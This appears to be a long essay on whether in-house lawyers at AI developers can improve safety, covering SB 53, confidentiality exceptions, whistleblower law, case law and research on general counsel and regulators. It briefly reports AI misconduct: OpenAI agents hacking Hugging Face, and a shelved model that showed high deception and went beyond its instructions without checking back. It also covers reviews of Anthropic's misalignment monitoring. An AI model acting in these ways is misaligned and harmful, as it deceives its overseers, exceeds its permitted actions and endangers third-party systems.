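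It can be hard to tell whether a risk was lawful, even after an accident. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thought it was a mistake to make it so narrow. But OpenAI's own framework may have applied to the attack. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to meet the framework's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires certain safeguards before development can continue. If he was right, a lawyer at OpenAI might have been able to demand a halt to work on the unreleased model.

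### How much the AI statutes help

Before 2026, a developer that skipped a promised test broke its promise, and may also have violated a consumer protection law if customers had relied on it. SB 53 now makes the promise binding, so counsel can tell executives that they are legally required to wait for the test, not just that they should. This strengthens the case for working inside a developer more than any change in legal ethics over the past few years.

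The improvement depends on what the company promised, because a lawyer can insist only on promises that are still in the text of its safety plan. Singer and colleagues explain that SB 53 relies on developers to design their own risk practices and leaves government bodies to verify their claims. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project described the act's standard to Nolan as a low "floor", because a company chooses its own safety plan and can change it as needed. The Midas Project claims in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that commitments consistently seem to give way when they conflict with a release.

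Two other duties can help counsel raise safety concerns. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their *internal* use of models, normally every three months, so counsel has a regular reason to ask which models the company is using before release. Once Illinois's audits begin, executives may also take counsel's warning about a gap more seriously if an auditor is likely to find it too.

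Stricter law would also help, and a lawyer may advise a client to support it. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### Whether a small chance of mass death is "reasonably certain"

*Rule 1.6* of the Model Rules contains the most important exception to confidentiality for anyone worried about catastrophe. It lets a lawyer reveal what they reasonably believe necessary "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm." The exception doesn't require the client to have broken any law, so it could apply to the lawful release of an AI system.

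The ABA once limited the exception to imminent harm. FindLaw gives the example of a company that dumps plutonium that will take years to reach the groundwater. The company's lawyer had to stay silent under the older rule because no death was imminent. The official comment, as published by the North Dakota Courts, now also covers later harm if there is a "present and substantial threat" of it. The comment's example, which the Oregon State Bar quotes, is a client who has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may tell the authorities if there is a present and substantial risk that someone who drinks the water will contract a life-threatening disease.

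Whether this helps with AI depends on how the risk is distributed. Suppose a factory's waste gives each of 100,000 residents a separate 0.1% chance of a fatal cancer. On average 100 of them will die, and it is practically certain that some will, although nobody can say who. Now suppose a new model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that would kill 10,000 people. The average is again 100 deaths, but there is a 99% chance that nobody dies. A rule that requires death to be reasonably certain therefore distinguishes the two cases, even though their expected deaths are equal.

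The best argument for disclosure in the second case is that a threat can be "substantial" even if it is unlikely. A 1% chance of killing 10,000 people is a substantial threat in ordinary speech, and no engineer would accept it in a bridge. Flatt argues in *Disclosing the Danger* that these exceptions could permit, or in some states even require, lawyers to disclose clients' greenhouse gas emissions. If courts accepted that, the exceptions would apply even when the victims are unknown and the harm is spread across the world. But climate change resembles the factory more than the model, because the total harm is close to certain even though each person's share isn't.

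Other considerations point against disclosure. The comments are only guidance and can't replace the rule's "reasonably certain" standard. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* explains that the threshold is the same whether a state permits disclosure or requires it. Illinois requires it, so if a 1% risk were enough, every lawyer there who believed in such a risk would have to report the client, and judges are unlikely to want that. A lawyer also needs evidence, and Bassingthwaighte's *The Interplay Between the Duty to Maintain Client Confidences and Courthouse Security* describes a general consensus that generalised discomfort about a client isn't enough. The skipped test makes evidence harder to get, because its results might have justified disclosure.

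A 1% chance therefore almost certainly doesn't meet the test, and a lawyer who disclosed on that basis would risk their licence. If logs showed that the released model had given a particular group working instructions for a pathogen, and that the group had bought the materials, most lawyers would call the threat present and substantial, but it would be too late to stop the release.

### What whistleblower laws add for lawyers

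According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that late amendments narrowed. A lawyer who decides which incidents to report could well be covered, but one who negotiates data-centre leases probably isn't.

SB 53 contains no exception to a lawyer's duty of confidentiality. A lawyer who reported the skipped test to the attorney general might argue that the act lets covered employees report there and doesn't exclude lawyers. But the act provides that nothing in it relieves anyone of duties under other law, and California's general whistleblower statute lets employers act against employees who breach attorney-client privilege. A court would more likely find that the lawyer had broken the confidentiality rule.

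Reporting inside the company is much safer. SB 53 protects covered employees who warn a superior, which Luskin (2025) welcomes in an otherwise critical article. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give the person who reported monthly updates. Every quarter, they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. If the company retaliates, the employee can ask a court for a temporary order, which stays in force during an appeal.

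Federal securities law gives more options to lawyers at companies that have sold shares to the public or filed to do so. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules for lawyers, known as Part 205, a lawyer who represents such a company before the commission must report evidence of a material violation to its chief legal officer or chief executive. If they don't respond properly, the lawyer must go to the board or one of its committees. The lawyer may also tell the commission, without the client's consent, to prevent a violation likely to cause substantial financial harm to the company or investors. A skipped test could qualify if the developer had told investors that it tests every model. These rules already apply to lawyers for Google's parent company, and Anthropic's planned share offering extends them to its in-house lawyers too. But the rules protect people's investments, and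 they cover a danger to the public only when investors should also know about it.

The Ninth Circuit's *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories* (2019) shows what can happen to a lawyer who reports suspected misconduct to the board. Sanford Wadler was general counsel of Bio-Rad, which sells medical and laboratory products. In February 2013 he sent the board's audit committee a memo saying he believed that employees in China had bribed customers and kept inadequate records, and that senior managers must have known. His evidence included contracts without anti-bribery terms and about 160 sets of sales documents, 30% of which were consistent with a scheme to add free goods to shipments.

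The committee hired an outside law firm, which reported on 4 June that it had found no evidence of a violation in China. The chief executive fired Wadler three days later. Bio-Rad maintained that Wadler had performed poorly and got on badly with management, but a jury found that the company had retaliated against him. It had to pay him $10.92 million plus interest: $2.96 million in lost earnings, another $2.96 million because the Dodd-Frank Act doubles that amount, and $5 million in punitive damages.

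Wadler lost part of his award on appeal. The Supreme Court had by then ruled that Dodd-Frank's protection doesn't cover purely internal reports, so the judges removed the $2.96 million that doubling had added. They also set aside the verdict under the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act because the trial judge had misinformed the jury about which laws the act covered. But they upheld his claim that the firing violated California public policy, which supported the remaining $7.96 million. The reasoning should reassure cautious lawyers because Wadler didn't have to prove that anyone had paid a bribe, only that he reasonably suspected it.

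The trial judge let him use privileged documents to prove his case, holding that the federal rules displaced California's stricter one. The appeal judges rejected Bio-Rad's challenges to the trial court's evidence rulings. A lawyer suing over a lawful AI release would have no federal securities rule to rely on, and might not be able to use the documents showing why they were fired.

The lawyer lost completely in the Second Circuit's *Fair Laboratory Practices Assocs. v. Quest Diagnostics, Inc.* (2013). Mark Bibi had been general counsel of Unilab, a medical-testing company that Quest later bought. In 2000 he told Unilab's chief executive that its discounts might amount to illegal kickbacks, but he never told the board. Management allegedly excluded him, and he had lost the post by March. Five years later he and two other former executives formed a partnership to sue on the government's behalf.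 If the government recovered money, the partnership would be entitled to a share, and Bibi would get 29% of that share.

New York's rules let a lawyer reveal confidences to prevent a crime, and the judges agreed that Bibi could reasonably have believed in 2005 that the companies intended to commit one. But they found that he had revealed more than he needed to. His partners had run the company and, by the partnership's own account, knew enough to sue without him. The court upheld an order dismissing the case and barring the partnership, all three men and their outside lawyers from suing again on the same facts. The government could still have sued but chose not to.

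Crowell & Moring's *FCA Does Not Authorize In-House Counsel/Relator to Reveal Client Confidences* (2013) notes that the court did not bar all in-house lawyers from using client information in such cases. Anyone in Bibi's position would still be wise to leave the lawsuit to a colleague who isn't a lawyer. Counsel would likewise be wise to leave reporting the skipped test to an engineer who knows about it. The engineer can report it to the attorney general with SB 53's protection and doesn't need counsel's files to do so. Counsel shouldn't give the engineer confidential information to report, because Bibi's disclosures to his partners were the reason their case failed.

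### Taking a compliance post instead

Working as a compliance officer or safety policy manager does little by itself to free a lawyer from these limits. According to the ABA, general law determines whether someone is acting as a client's lawyer, and the answer can depend on the facts. If executives ask a lawyer who heads compliance whether a release is legal, and reasonably treat the answer as legal advice, the duty of confidentiality probably covers that conversation. Legal and non-legal roles often overlap, and the Association of Corporate Counsel reports that nearly 70% of chief legal officers oversee at least two departments outside law, such as compliance or government affairs. Bibi handled both law and compliance at Unilab, and the courts held him to a lawyer's duties.

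A lawyer whose job involves no legal advice in practice has more freedom to report problems. Someone who tracks whether teams complete promised tests, and refers every legal question to the legal department, doesn't learn about a skipped test as the company's lawyer. They would fit SB 53's definition of a protected employee better than most lawyers, and could report the problem to the attorney general. They would still have to honour lawful confidentiality agreements and keep secret anything they had learned earlier as the company's counsel. The bar could also discipline them for dishonesty, and conflict rules could limit their later legal work.

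Conversations with a compliance officer who isn't giving legal advice generally aren't privileged, so a court can order the company to hand over records of them. Executives who know this may tell the compliance officer less. A safety-minded lawyer therefore has to choose between hearing more in a legal post and being freer to report in a compliance post. The legal post is probably better if the company's board listens, but if it doesn't, a compliance officer can at least go to the state.

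Anyone who takes the compliance post should keep it separate from the role of lawyer from the start. The job description should exclude legal advice, and the officer should decline to give it even when a colleague only wants a quick answer.

### England and the European Union

English solicitors also owe their clients loyalty and confidentiality, but their regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, ranks the duties more explicitly. Its principles include upholding the rule of law and acting in each client's best interests. If the principles conflict, those that protect the wider public interest come first. A solicitor at a developer in London could cite this rule when refusing to help mislead the UK's AI Security Institute about a test.

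The ranking doesn't create a general right to disclose dangers. Solicitors must keep clients' affairs confidential unless the client consents or the law permits or requires disclosure. Under the authority's guidance, disclosure may be justified to prevent a crime likely to cause serious bodily harm, which is closer to California's rule than to the ABA's. English whistleblower law doesn't help much, because it excludes privileged information that a lawyer received while giving legal advice. If a release is lawful but reckless, a solicitor has about the same options as an American lawyer, which are to advise, go to the board, or resign.

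In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that privilege didn't protect two emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer in a European Commission competition investigation. Officials had copied the emails while searching offices in England. The lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar, but the judges reasoned that an employee depends too heavily on the company to be as independent as an outside lawyer, whatever the bar's ethical rules require. Under an earlier ruling, privilege covers an outside lawyer's advice only if the lawyer is entitled to practise in a member state, so advice from an American firm might not be privileged.

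The case concerned competition law, but the Commission could use the same reasoning when it investigates a developer under the AI Act. Officials might then obtain an email in which in-house counsel warned that the company was about to skip a test it had promised to run. Some executives would react by asking counsel fewer questions, or by sending the difficult ones to an outside European firm. Others would take a written warning more seriously because an official might read it. Counsel must be loyal to the client, so they cannot write the email to create evidence against the company, but they can write it to give honest advice and can truthfully mention who else might see it.

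## Whether company lawyers change what companies do

Company lawyers can warn executives, go to the board or resign, but these steps make the public safer only if the company then behaves differently. Most research on whether lawyers change company behavior concerns accounting and data protection. There are too few AI developers for a statistical study of their legal departments, so the evidence about them comes from a handful of decisions that became public.

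### What happened after companies hired executive lawyers

In *Executive Lawyers*, Morse, Wang and Wu (2016) used data on large American public companies from 1995 to 2012 to study whether general counsel act as gatekeepers, professionals who can stop misconduct by refusing advice, approval or a signature. They called a general counsel an "executive lawyer" if that person was among the company's best-paid officers for at least three years. The share of companies with an executive lawyer rose from a third in 1995 to 44% in 2012.

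Companies that hire executive lawyers tend to have had more trouble beforehand, so comparing them directly with companies that have none would be misleading. The researchers therefore estimated each company's chance of hiring an executive lawyer from its past violations, size, profits, debts, age and other features. They matched each company that hired one with three that didn't but had a similar chance of doing so, in the same year and broad industry. Then they compared how the two groups changed between the two years before the hire and the two years after it. If violations fell by two percentage points among the hiring companies and by half a point among the others, the researchers would attribute a drop of 1.5 points to the hire. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession, would not affect the estimate.

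The comparison covered 536 hiring companies and 792 matched ones.

| Type of trouble | Hiring companies affected in a typical year beforehand | Estimated fall after the hire |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting misconduct that led to federal enforcement | 3.3% | 44–51% |
| Alleged insider trading by executives | 1.5% | 47–60% |
| Securities fraud class actions | 5.4% | 31–32% |
| Lawsuits of any kind that ended in a payment | 7.8% | 33–34% |

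The study classes accounting misconduct and insider trading as compliance breaches, which fell by 50% on average. It classes the lawsuits as monitoring breaches, meaning signs of a wider failure to monitor the company, and these fell by 32%. The effect looks smaller in absolute terms. Accounting misconduct was already rare, and the estimated fall was about three percentage points over two years, or roughly one case avoided for every 30 to 35 companies that hired an executive lawyer.

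The main weakness of the comparison is that a company may hire an executive lawyer because it is already changing. A new chief executive cleaning up after a scandal might appoint a respected lawyer, replace the finance team and dismiss the worst offenders in the same year, and the comparison would then count their combined effect as the lawyer's. Morse and colleagues looked for signs of a general clean-up and found that hiring companies did not add independent directors, attract more institutional investors or strengthen shareholders' rights at the same time. These measures are coarse, though, and wouldn't reveal a bigger audit budget. The researchers think the comparison probably understates the lawyers' effect, because companies that expect trouble have the most reason to hire a lawyer, and their violations might otherwise have risen.

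The study's selection criteria may also overstate how much lawyers prevent misconduct. It counted only lawyers who stayed for at least three years, so it would miss one whom the company fired after six months for objecting to a deal. It also left out lawsuits that courts dismissed or that ended without a payment, so a lawyer who got better at getting lawsuits dismissed would seem to have prevented misconduct.

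The study also followed general counsel who moved between companies, to test whether violations rose or fell depending on who held the job. The lawyer's identity explained an extra 4.5% of the variation in compliance breaches and 7.2% in monitoring breaches. Across all the outcomes, it explained about half as much as the chief executive's identity. This supports the idea that one careful person can make a difference, but it may also reflect companies intent on reform recruiting more careful lawyers.

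### Pay and the edge of the law

The same researchers tested whether shares and options distract lawyers from gatekeeping. They measured the incentive by how much a lawyer gains when the share price rises by 1%. The average was $55,000, the same gain as from holding $5.5 million in ordinary shares. Because companies don't hand out shares at random, the researchers compared lawyers who came from other companies with lawyers who came from law firms. They assumed that lawyers straight from a law firm would at first respond less to the share price, because they had cautious habits and a professional reputation to protect.

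In one paper, hiring an executive lawyer was associated with 31.4% less securities fraud on average, but only 6.6% less when the lawyer had unusually high equity pay. That gap of about 25 percentage points is roughly four-fifths of the average reduction. The paper's abstract describes it as preventing 25% fewer breaches, which sounds like a loss of only a quarter.

Equity pay had no measurable effect on accounting misconduct or insider trading. The general counsel has to sign forms in both areas, and Morse and colleagues suggest that the reputational damage from a violation is enough to outweigh the incentive. The precise figures are less certain than the overall pattern. In the strictest version of the test, equity pay had no statistically significant effect on lawsuits in general. Smith School of Business' *Are Internal Watchdogs More Like Bloodhounds or Poodles?* summarises an earlier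 draft that put the fall in securities fraud at 43%, about ten points higher than in the published version.

Hopkins, Maydew and Venkatachalam (2015), in *Corporate general counsel and financial reporting quality*, found that companies whose general counsel was one of the five best-paid officers had more aggressive accounting than others. This included how they managed the money set aside for losing lawsuits, an estimate that depends heavily on legal judgement. But the highly paid lawyers also helped keep their companies within accepted accounting rules. They appeared to tolerate moderately aggressive conduct and stop it before it broke securities law. It is hard to tell whether the highly paid lawyer or the aggressive accounting came first, since a company with aggressive accounts may need a more expensive lawyer.

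Both studies suggest that well-paid company lawyers enforce clear legal limits but let the company go right up to them. That is less encouraging where a developer sets its own limits, because an executive lawyer might reliably stop a false statement in a release report and still approve a safety framework that requires very little.

Neither study measures protection against a rare disaster. Researchers can count fraud cases, but if a lawyer cut the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the difference would almost certainly not show up in any data.

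### How in-house lawyers compete for influence

Richard Moorhead and Steven Vaughan interviewed 67 in-house lawyers and senior compliance staff in England and Wales, and surveyed 400 in-house lawyers in business, government and charities. They describe the results in *The Tournament of Influence* (The Practice, 2019), an article based on their book with Cristina Godinho.

The "tournament" is the competition among colleagues for a say in decisions. Managers can avoid a lawyer they find obstructive, so in-house lawyers try hard to seem helpful, and each refusal uses up goodwill they may need later. When a lot is at stake, a lawyer may need allies around the company before saying no. One interviewee described "shouty man syndrome", in which a colleague insists that something is urgent and the lawyer gives way, even though doing so is wrong in the long run. Heineman advises lawyers to be partners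 as well as guardians, which means accepting this competition as part of the job, but the interviews suggest that being a good partner can gradually weaken a lawyer's judgement as a guardian.

Almost half of the lawyers surveyed said their organisation had acted against legal advice on important matters. Lawyers often advise against lawful but risky actions, so this doesn't mean that half the organisations broke the law. About 40% had to advise at least sometimes on legally or ethically debatable actions. 65% said their main priority had to be achieving what the organisation wanted, and 36% agreed that lawyers should identify loopholes that benefit the business. Nine per cent thought they should avoid saying no even when they had no lawful alternative to suggest.

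Moorhead and Vaughan couldn't observe misconduct, so they used psychological questionnaires that other researchers had linked to misconduct. Lawyers who thought their job included exploiting legal uncertainty did worse on these measures, and those who valued independence did better. Results were mixed for lawyers who cared about the business's success. The survey can't show whether the job changed people's attitudes or people with those attitudes chose the job.

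A company can also limit its lawyers' influence by asking them a narrow question. The article in The Practice describes a hypothetical ride-hailing company whose chief executive wants to stop regulators from booking test rides through its app. Counsel thinks a prosecution would be slightly more likely than not to succeed, but that prosecutors probably wouldn't bring one. The chief executive then asks only whether there are "clear legal barriers", and wants a yes or no for the board. Counsel could truthfully answer no, and the directors would never hear about the risk of prosecution.

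A developer's executives could do the same by asking whether the safety framework "clearly" requires a particular test. Counsel who cares about the answer should answer the question and then tell the directors what else they need to know, even if nobody asked.

### How paperwork comes to define the law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained in *Working Law* (2016) how companies can shape the meaning of the laws meant to govern them. Her main example was American employment law.

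1. Congress banned discrimination at work in 1964 but said little about what an employer had to do to comply.
2. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap. They recommended written policies and internal grievance procedures, and told employers that these would help them in court before many judges had said so.
3. Employers copied one another until the policies and procedures became a normal sign of a responsible company.
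4. Managers ran the procedures according to their own priorities. They often treated a complaint about discrimination as a personality clash or a case of poor management, and dealt with it through a transfer or some training.
5. Employees who had been through the procedure often saw no point in suing. If they had skipped it, lawyers might think their case too weak to take.
6. When cases did reach court, employers pointed to their procedures. Judges increasingly accepted these as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked.

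By the last step, a document that began as one guess about how to obey the law has become part of what the law requires. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a sample of more than a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges became more likely over time to defer to companies' procedures, and that they deferred more often when the plaintiff had little power.

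Judges can still examine how a procedure works. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), the Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. But the city lost because it had never given its harassment policy to its beach lifeguards.

Some internal arrangements also change what companies do. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, while making particular people or committees responsible for progress worked better. A safety framework that names the person who must approve a release may therefore be more effective than one that commits the company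 to annual training.

AI safety law could follow the same path as employment law. Suppose developers' frameworks promise "appropriate evaluation" of whether a model could escape human control. Law firms circulate a standard clause, and most developers settle on the same cheap test, because it is hard to call a company careless for doing what its competitors do. Auditors in Illinois check that each company ran the test. A model then causes harm, and a judge has to decide whether its developer took reasonable care. The developer can show that most of the industry used the test, even if engineers had known for a year that it missed the danger. No one in this example has to have broken the law, and the lawyer who drafted the clause may have cared a great deal about safety. SB 53 would shorten the process, because it already makes each company's own framework the standard.

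### Privacy officers

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached more favourable conclusions about compliance staff. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed US chief privacy officers whom others in the field had identified as leaders. The country had no general privacy statute, and many critics expected companies to do little. But these officers described senior jobs in which they advised top executives and helped design products. They tried to meet customers' expectations as well as the letter of the law.

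The officers gave much of the credit to the Federal Trade Commission, which could bring cases over "unfair" or "deceptive" practices. Companies couldn't predict what it would object to next. State laws requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches also helped, because they made failures public. In *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan extended the research to four European countries. They found influential privacy officers in Germany too, while in France and Spain the work focused more on formal requirements.

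In Edelman's account, vague law lets companies decide what compliance means, but in Bamberger and Mulligan's, it made them do more than the minimum. The difference probably depends on how likely the law is to be enforced. A privacy officer who can say that the commission might sue over a new feature has an argument for being careful, and that argument is harder to dismiss when the law is vague. If nobody is likely to sue, vagueness mostly helps the executive who wants to go ahead.

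Ari Waldman tested the favourable account by interviewing less senior staff. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he spoke to engineers, other technologists and lawyers who drafted privacy notices. The engineers tended to think of privacy narrowly, as encryption or giving users notice, and privacy staff seldom took part in their design work. *Industry Unbound* (2021), which draws on more interviews and on companies' internal documents, describes privacy professionals who believed in their work. But much of that work consisted of forms, checklists and assessments that left the company's data collection largely unchanged.

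Facebook's experience fits Waldman's account. A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the company to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor check it every two years. The accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. But the company had learned in December 2015 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained Facebook users' data.

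The two sets of findings don't necessarily conflict. Bamberger and Mulligan chose successful senior officers. These officers may well have influenced the decisions they saw, but they also had reason to describe their own work favourably. Waldman's interviewees saw decisions that never reached those officers, though they weren't a random sample either. Neither project counted how many products changed because of a privacy officer. Someone considering a legal job at a developer could learn a lot by asking an engineer there, as well as the general counsel, when a lawyer last changed the plan for a model.

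### Three episodes at AI developers

OpenAI's exit agreements are the clearest case of a developer's legal documents working against safety. Departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned, potentially worth millions of dollars, if they didn't sign a promise not to criticise the company. This could have kept people with safety concerns quiet for years. The press reported the terms in May 2024, and Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about them. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* then reported that leaked documents with the equity terms carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would remove the non-disparagement clauses.

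There is some evidence about the lawyers' role, and it reflects poorly on them. According to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*, Jason Kwon, who had been OpenAI's top lawyer for part of the time the provision was in force, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. He said "the fact that it went this long before the catch is on me." Either no lawyer objected in about five years, or the objections failed. If Kwon's account is right, someone at OpenAI noticed the provision before the story broke, but the company announced the change only after former employees and journalists had made the terms public.

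Better news for safety came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. It dropped the release because of bad results in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

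It is not publicly known whether any lawyer played a part in that decision. OpenAI's lawyers had reasons to recommend it, since Florida's lawsuit was already under way and California announced its investigation that same month. They may have told executives that releasing a deceptive model then would be hard to defend, or executives may have decided from the test results before anyone asked a lawyer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes mainly technical checks, such as isolating models during research and monitoring their use inside the company. It also covers incident response and disclosure, which would normally involve lawyers more.

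The remaining episode concerns what outsiders may learn about a developer's risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued among other things that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (behaviour their developer did not intend). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

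The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to redact their review or stop its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a developer with that right could block a less favorable review, and the public might never find out.

The terms had improved by November, when METR published another review, on the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes much wider access to non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. It also thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning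 threshold for this kind of risk.

Lawyers normally draft terms like these, and a sentence letting an evaluator disclose a redaction could matter more than months of ordinary legal work. But no public source shows who negotiated the terms, or whether Anthropic's lawyers argued for more openness or less.

### When a lawyer is likely to have real influence

The statistical evidence is strongest for a clear legal duty. Executive lawyers' shareholdings did not seem to affect their work on the accounting and insider-trading rules, where the limits were fairly definite and the general counsel had to sign. The law can strengthen this effect by making particular people answer for what they sign. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Mark Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers to certify every quarter that it was following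 its privacy programme. A false certificate could expose them personally to civil and criminal penalties. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement, although its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives counsel a fairly clear limit to defend.

A credible enforcer matters about as much as a precise duty, because companies can easily discount even a precise duty if nobody checks compliance. The privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan studied relied on the threat of a federal case. In Moorhead and Vaughan's interviews, lawyers from industries with a history of scandals were more likely to say that their employers valued independent advice. The state lawsuits of 2026 have probably made counsel's warnings more persuasive at OpenAI, and to a lesser extent at its competitors.

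The evidence on access to the board is more mixed. Interviewees told Moorhead and Vaughan that people at the top of an organisation understood the need for independent lawyers better than people lower down, which is a reason to want direct access to the directors. Bad news can also stay at lower levels. At General Motors, lawyers handled claims over crashes involving a faulty ignition switch without telling the general counsel about the defect until shortly before the recall, according to Anton Valukas's 2014 report to the company's board. But Morse and colleagues found that hiring an executive lawyer was associated with a larger fall in accounting misconduct at poorly governed companies than at well-governed ones. The poorly governed companies may have had more to fix, and the researchers don't claim that hiring the lawyers caused the fall. A weak board is therefore a reason to be cautious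 about a job, but it doesn't prove that a lawyer there would achieve nothing.

Pay is the condition that an individual lawyer can do most to change. The research suggests that large equity awards weaken a lawyer's attention to risks that no specific rule covers, which include many of the worst risks at an AI developer. A lawyer who joins one could ask for more salary and fewer shares, and could arrange in advance to sell the shares on fixed dates once they can be sold. The lawyer would then have less to lose from advising the company to delay a release.

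## Whether the prospect of industry jobs weakens regulators

The prospect of higher pay can also affect lawyers while they still work for the government. A state lawyer investigating a developer may know that the developer, or the law firm defending it, could offer a much better-paid job next year. Critics of the revolving door expect that lawyer to go easy on the company, while defenders of the revolving door expect tougher enforcement, because good employers want people who have shown they can win. The case for government work depends partly on who is right, since one committed lawyer can't do much in an office whose other lawyers avoid difficult cases.

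Some officials trade favours for jobs. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo (2026), in *Leave the Door Open?*, recount how Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official, received a nine-month prison sentence for approving an overpriced contract with Boeing to improve her chances of working there. Prosecutors can rarely prove such a bargain. Most researchers study the subtler question of whether officials who want industry jobs make different decisions from colleagues who don't.

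### Trial lawyers at the SEC

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested both predictions at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices American securities markets. They used court records to identify 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over false accounts between 1990 and 2007, and then traced the lawyers' later careers. By the time the data ended, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms and 11% had gone elsewhere.

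The researchers measured aggressive enforcement by how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally. Charging the chief executive is a sign of aggressive enforcement because executives fight harder when their own careers are at stake, and they may have influence over the lawyer's next job. The researchers didn't count victories, because 93% of the cases settled and a settlement can follow from either weak or strong enforcement.

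Lawyers who later joined law firms differed little from their colleagues overall. They won more money in cases where the SEC collected any, but were no more likely to bring in criminal prosecutors or charge the chief executive. A clearer pattern appeared when the researchers counted how many cases in the sample each hiring firm had defended. Latham & Watkins, for example, had defended six. Each additional case defended by a lawyer's next firm was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive, though the last result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Lawyers enforced hardest when their next employer had the most use for SEC experience, as the skill account predicts.

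Perhaps the specialist firms hired the best lawyers. The study accounted for each lawyer's law school and experience, which are rough measures of ability. Even if talent explains the whole pattern, the lawyers who left had not been lenient with the companies they sued.

On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms worked in Washington, near the agency's senior officials, or when the defence firms employed many former SEC lawyers. Connections may be worth more than courtroom skill in both settings.

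A bigger objection is that the study covers only cases that reached court. Suppose a lawyer investigates ten companies, drops the two represented by a firm the lawyer hopes to join, and wins large penalties from the other eight. The study would include only the eight tough cases. The SEC doesn't publish the names of companies it investigated but never charged, so deHaan and colleagues tried an indirect test. Officials can't easily drop a case that the press is following, so a lenient lawyer would have to ask for milder penalties instead. The researchers found no sign of this.

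Most of the lawyers in the sample probably belonged to the SEC's trial unit, which takes over after the agency has decided to sue. They had little chance to drop a case at the start, and the study can't show the behavior of the investigators who did.

### Officials who turn down a raise

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used a salary threshold to study the motives of officials still in government. Senior federal employees may not contact their old agency on official matters, or work for foreign entities, for a year after leaving. These restrictions apply to anyone whose basic salary reaches the threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. An official who wants to sell their connections soon after leaving therefore has a reason to keep their salary just below it.

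Suppose an official earning $171,000 is offered a promotion that pays $5,000 more but puts them over the salary threshold above which officials who leave must wait before contacting former colleagues. An official with no plans to leave would accept. Another sees a 10% chance of leaving that year for a consultancy, which would pay $80,000 more to someone who can contact former colleagues immediately. Crossing the threshold would cost that official $8,000 on average, which is more than the raise, so they would turn the promotion down. If many officials make the same calculation, salaries will bunch just below the threshold.

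At some agencies, salaries do bunch just below the line. The Gupta Governance Institute's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), which summarizes an early version of the research, reports that these agencies had more than three and a half times as many employees within $5,000 below the line as within $5,000 above it. The rest of the government showed no similar pattern. The institute explains that the 23 million federal employees mentioned in the paper's abstract are yearly records, so someone who worked for ten years would count ten times.

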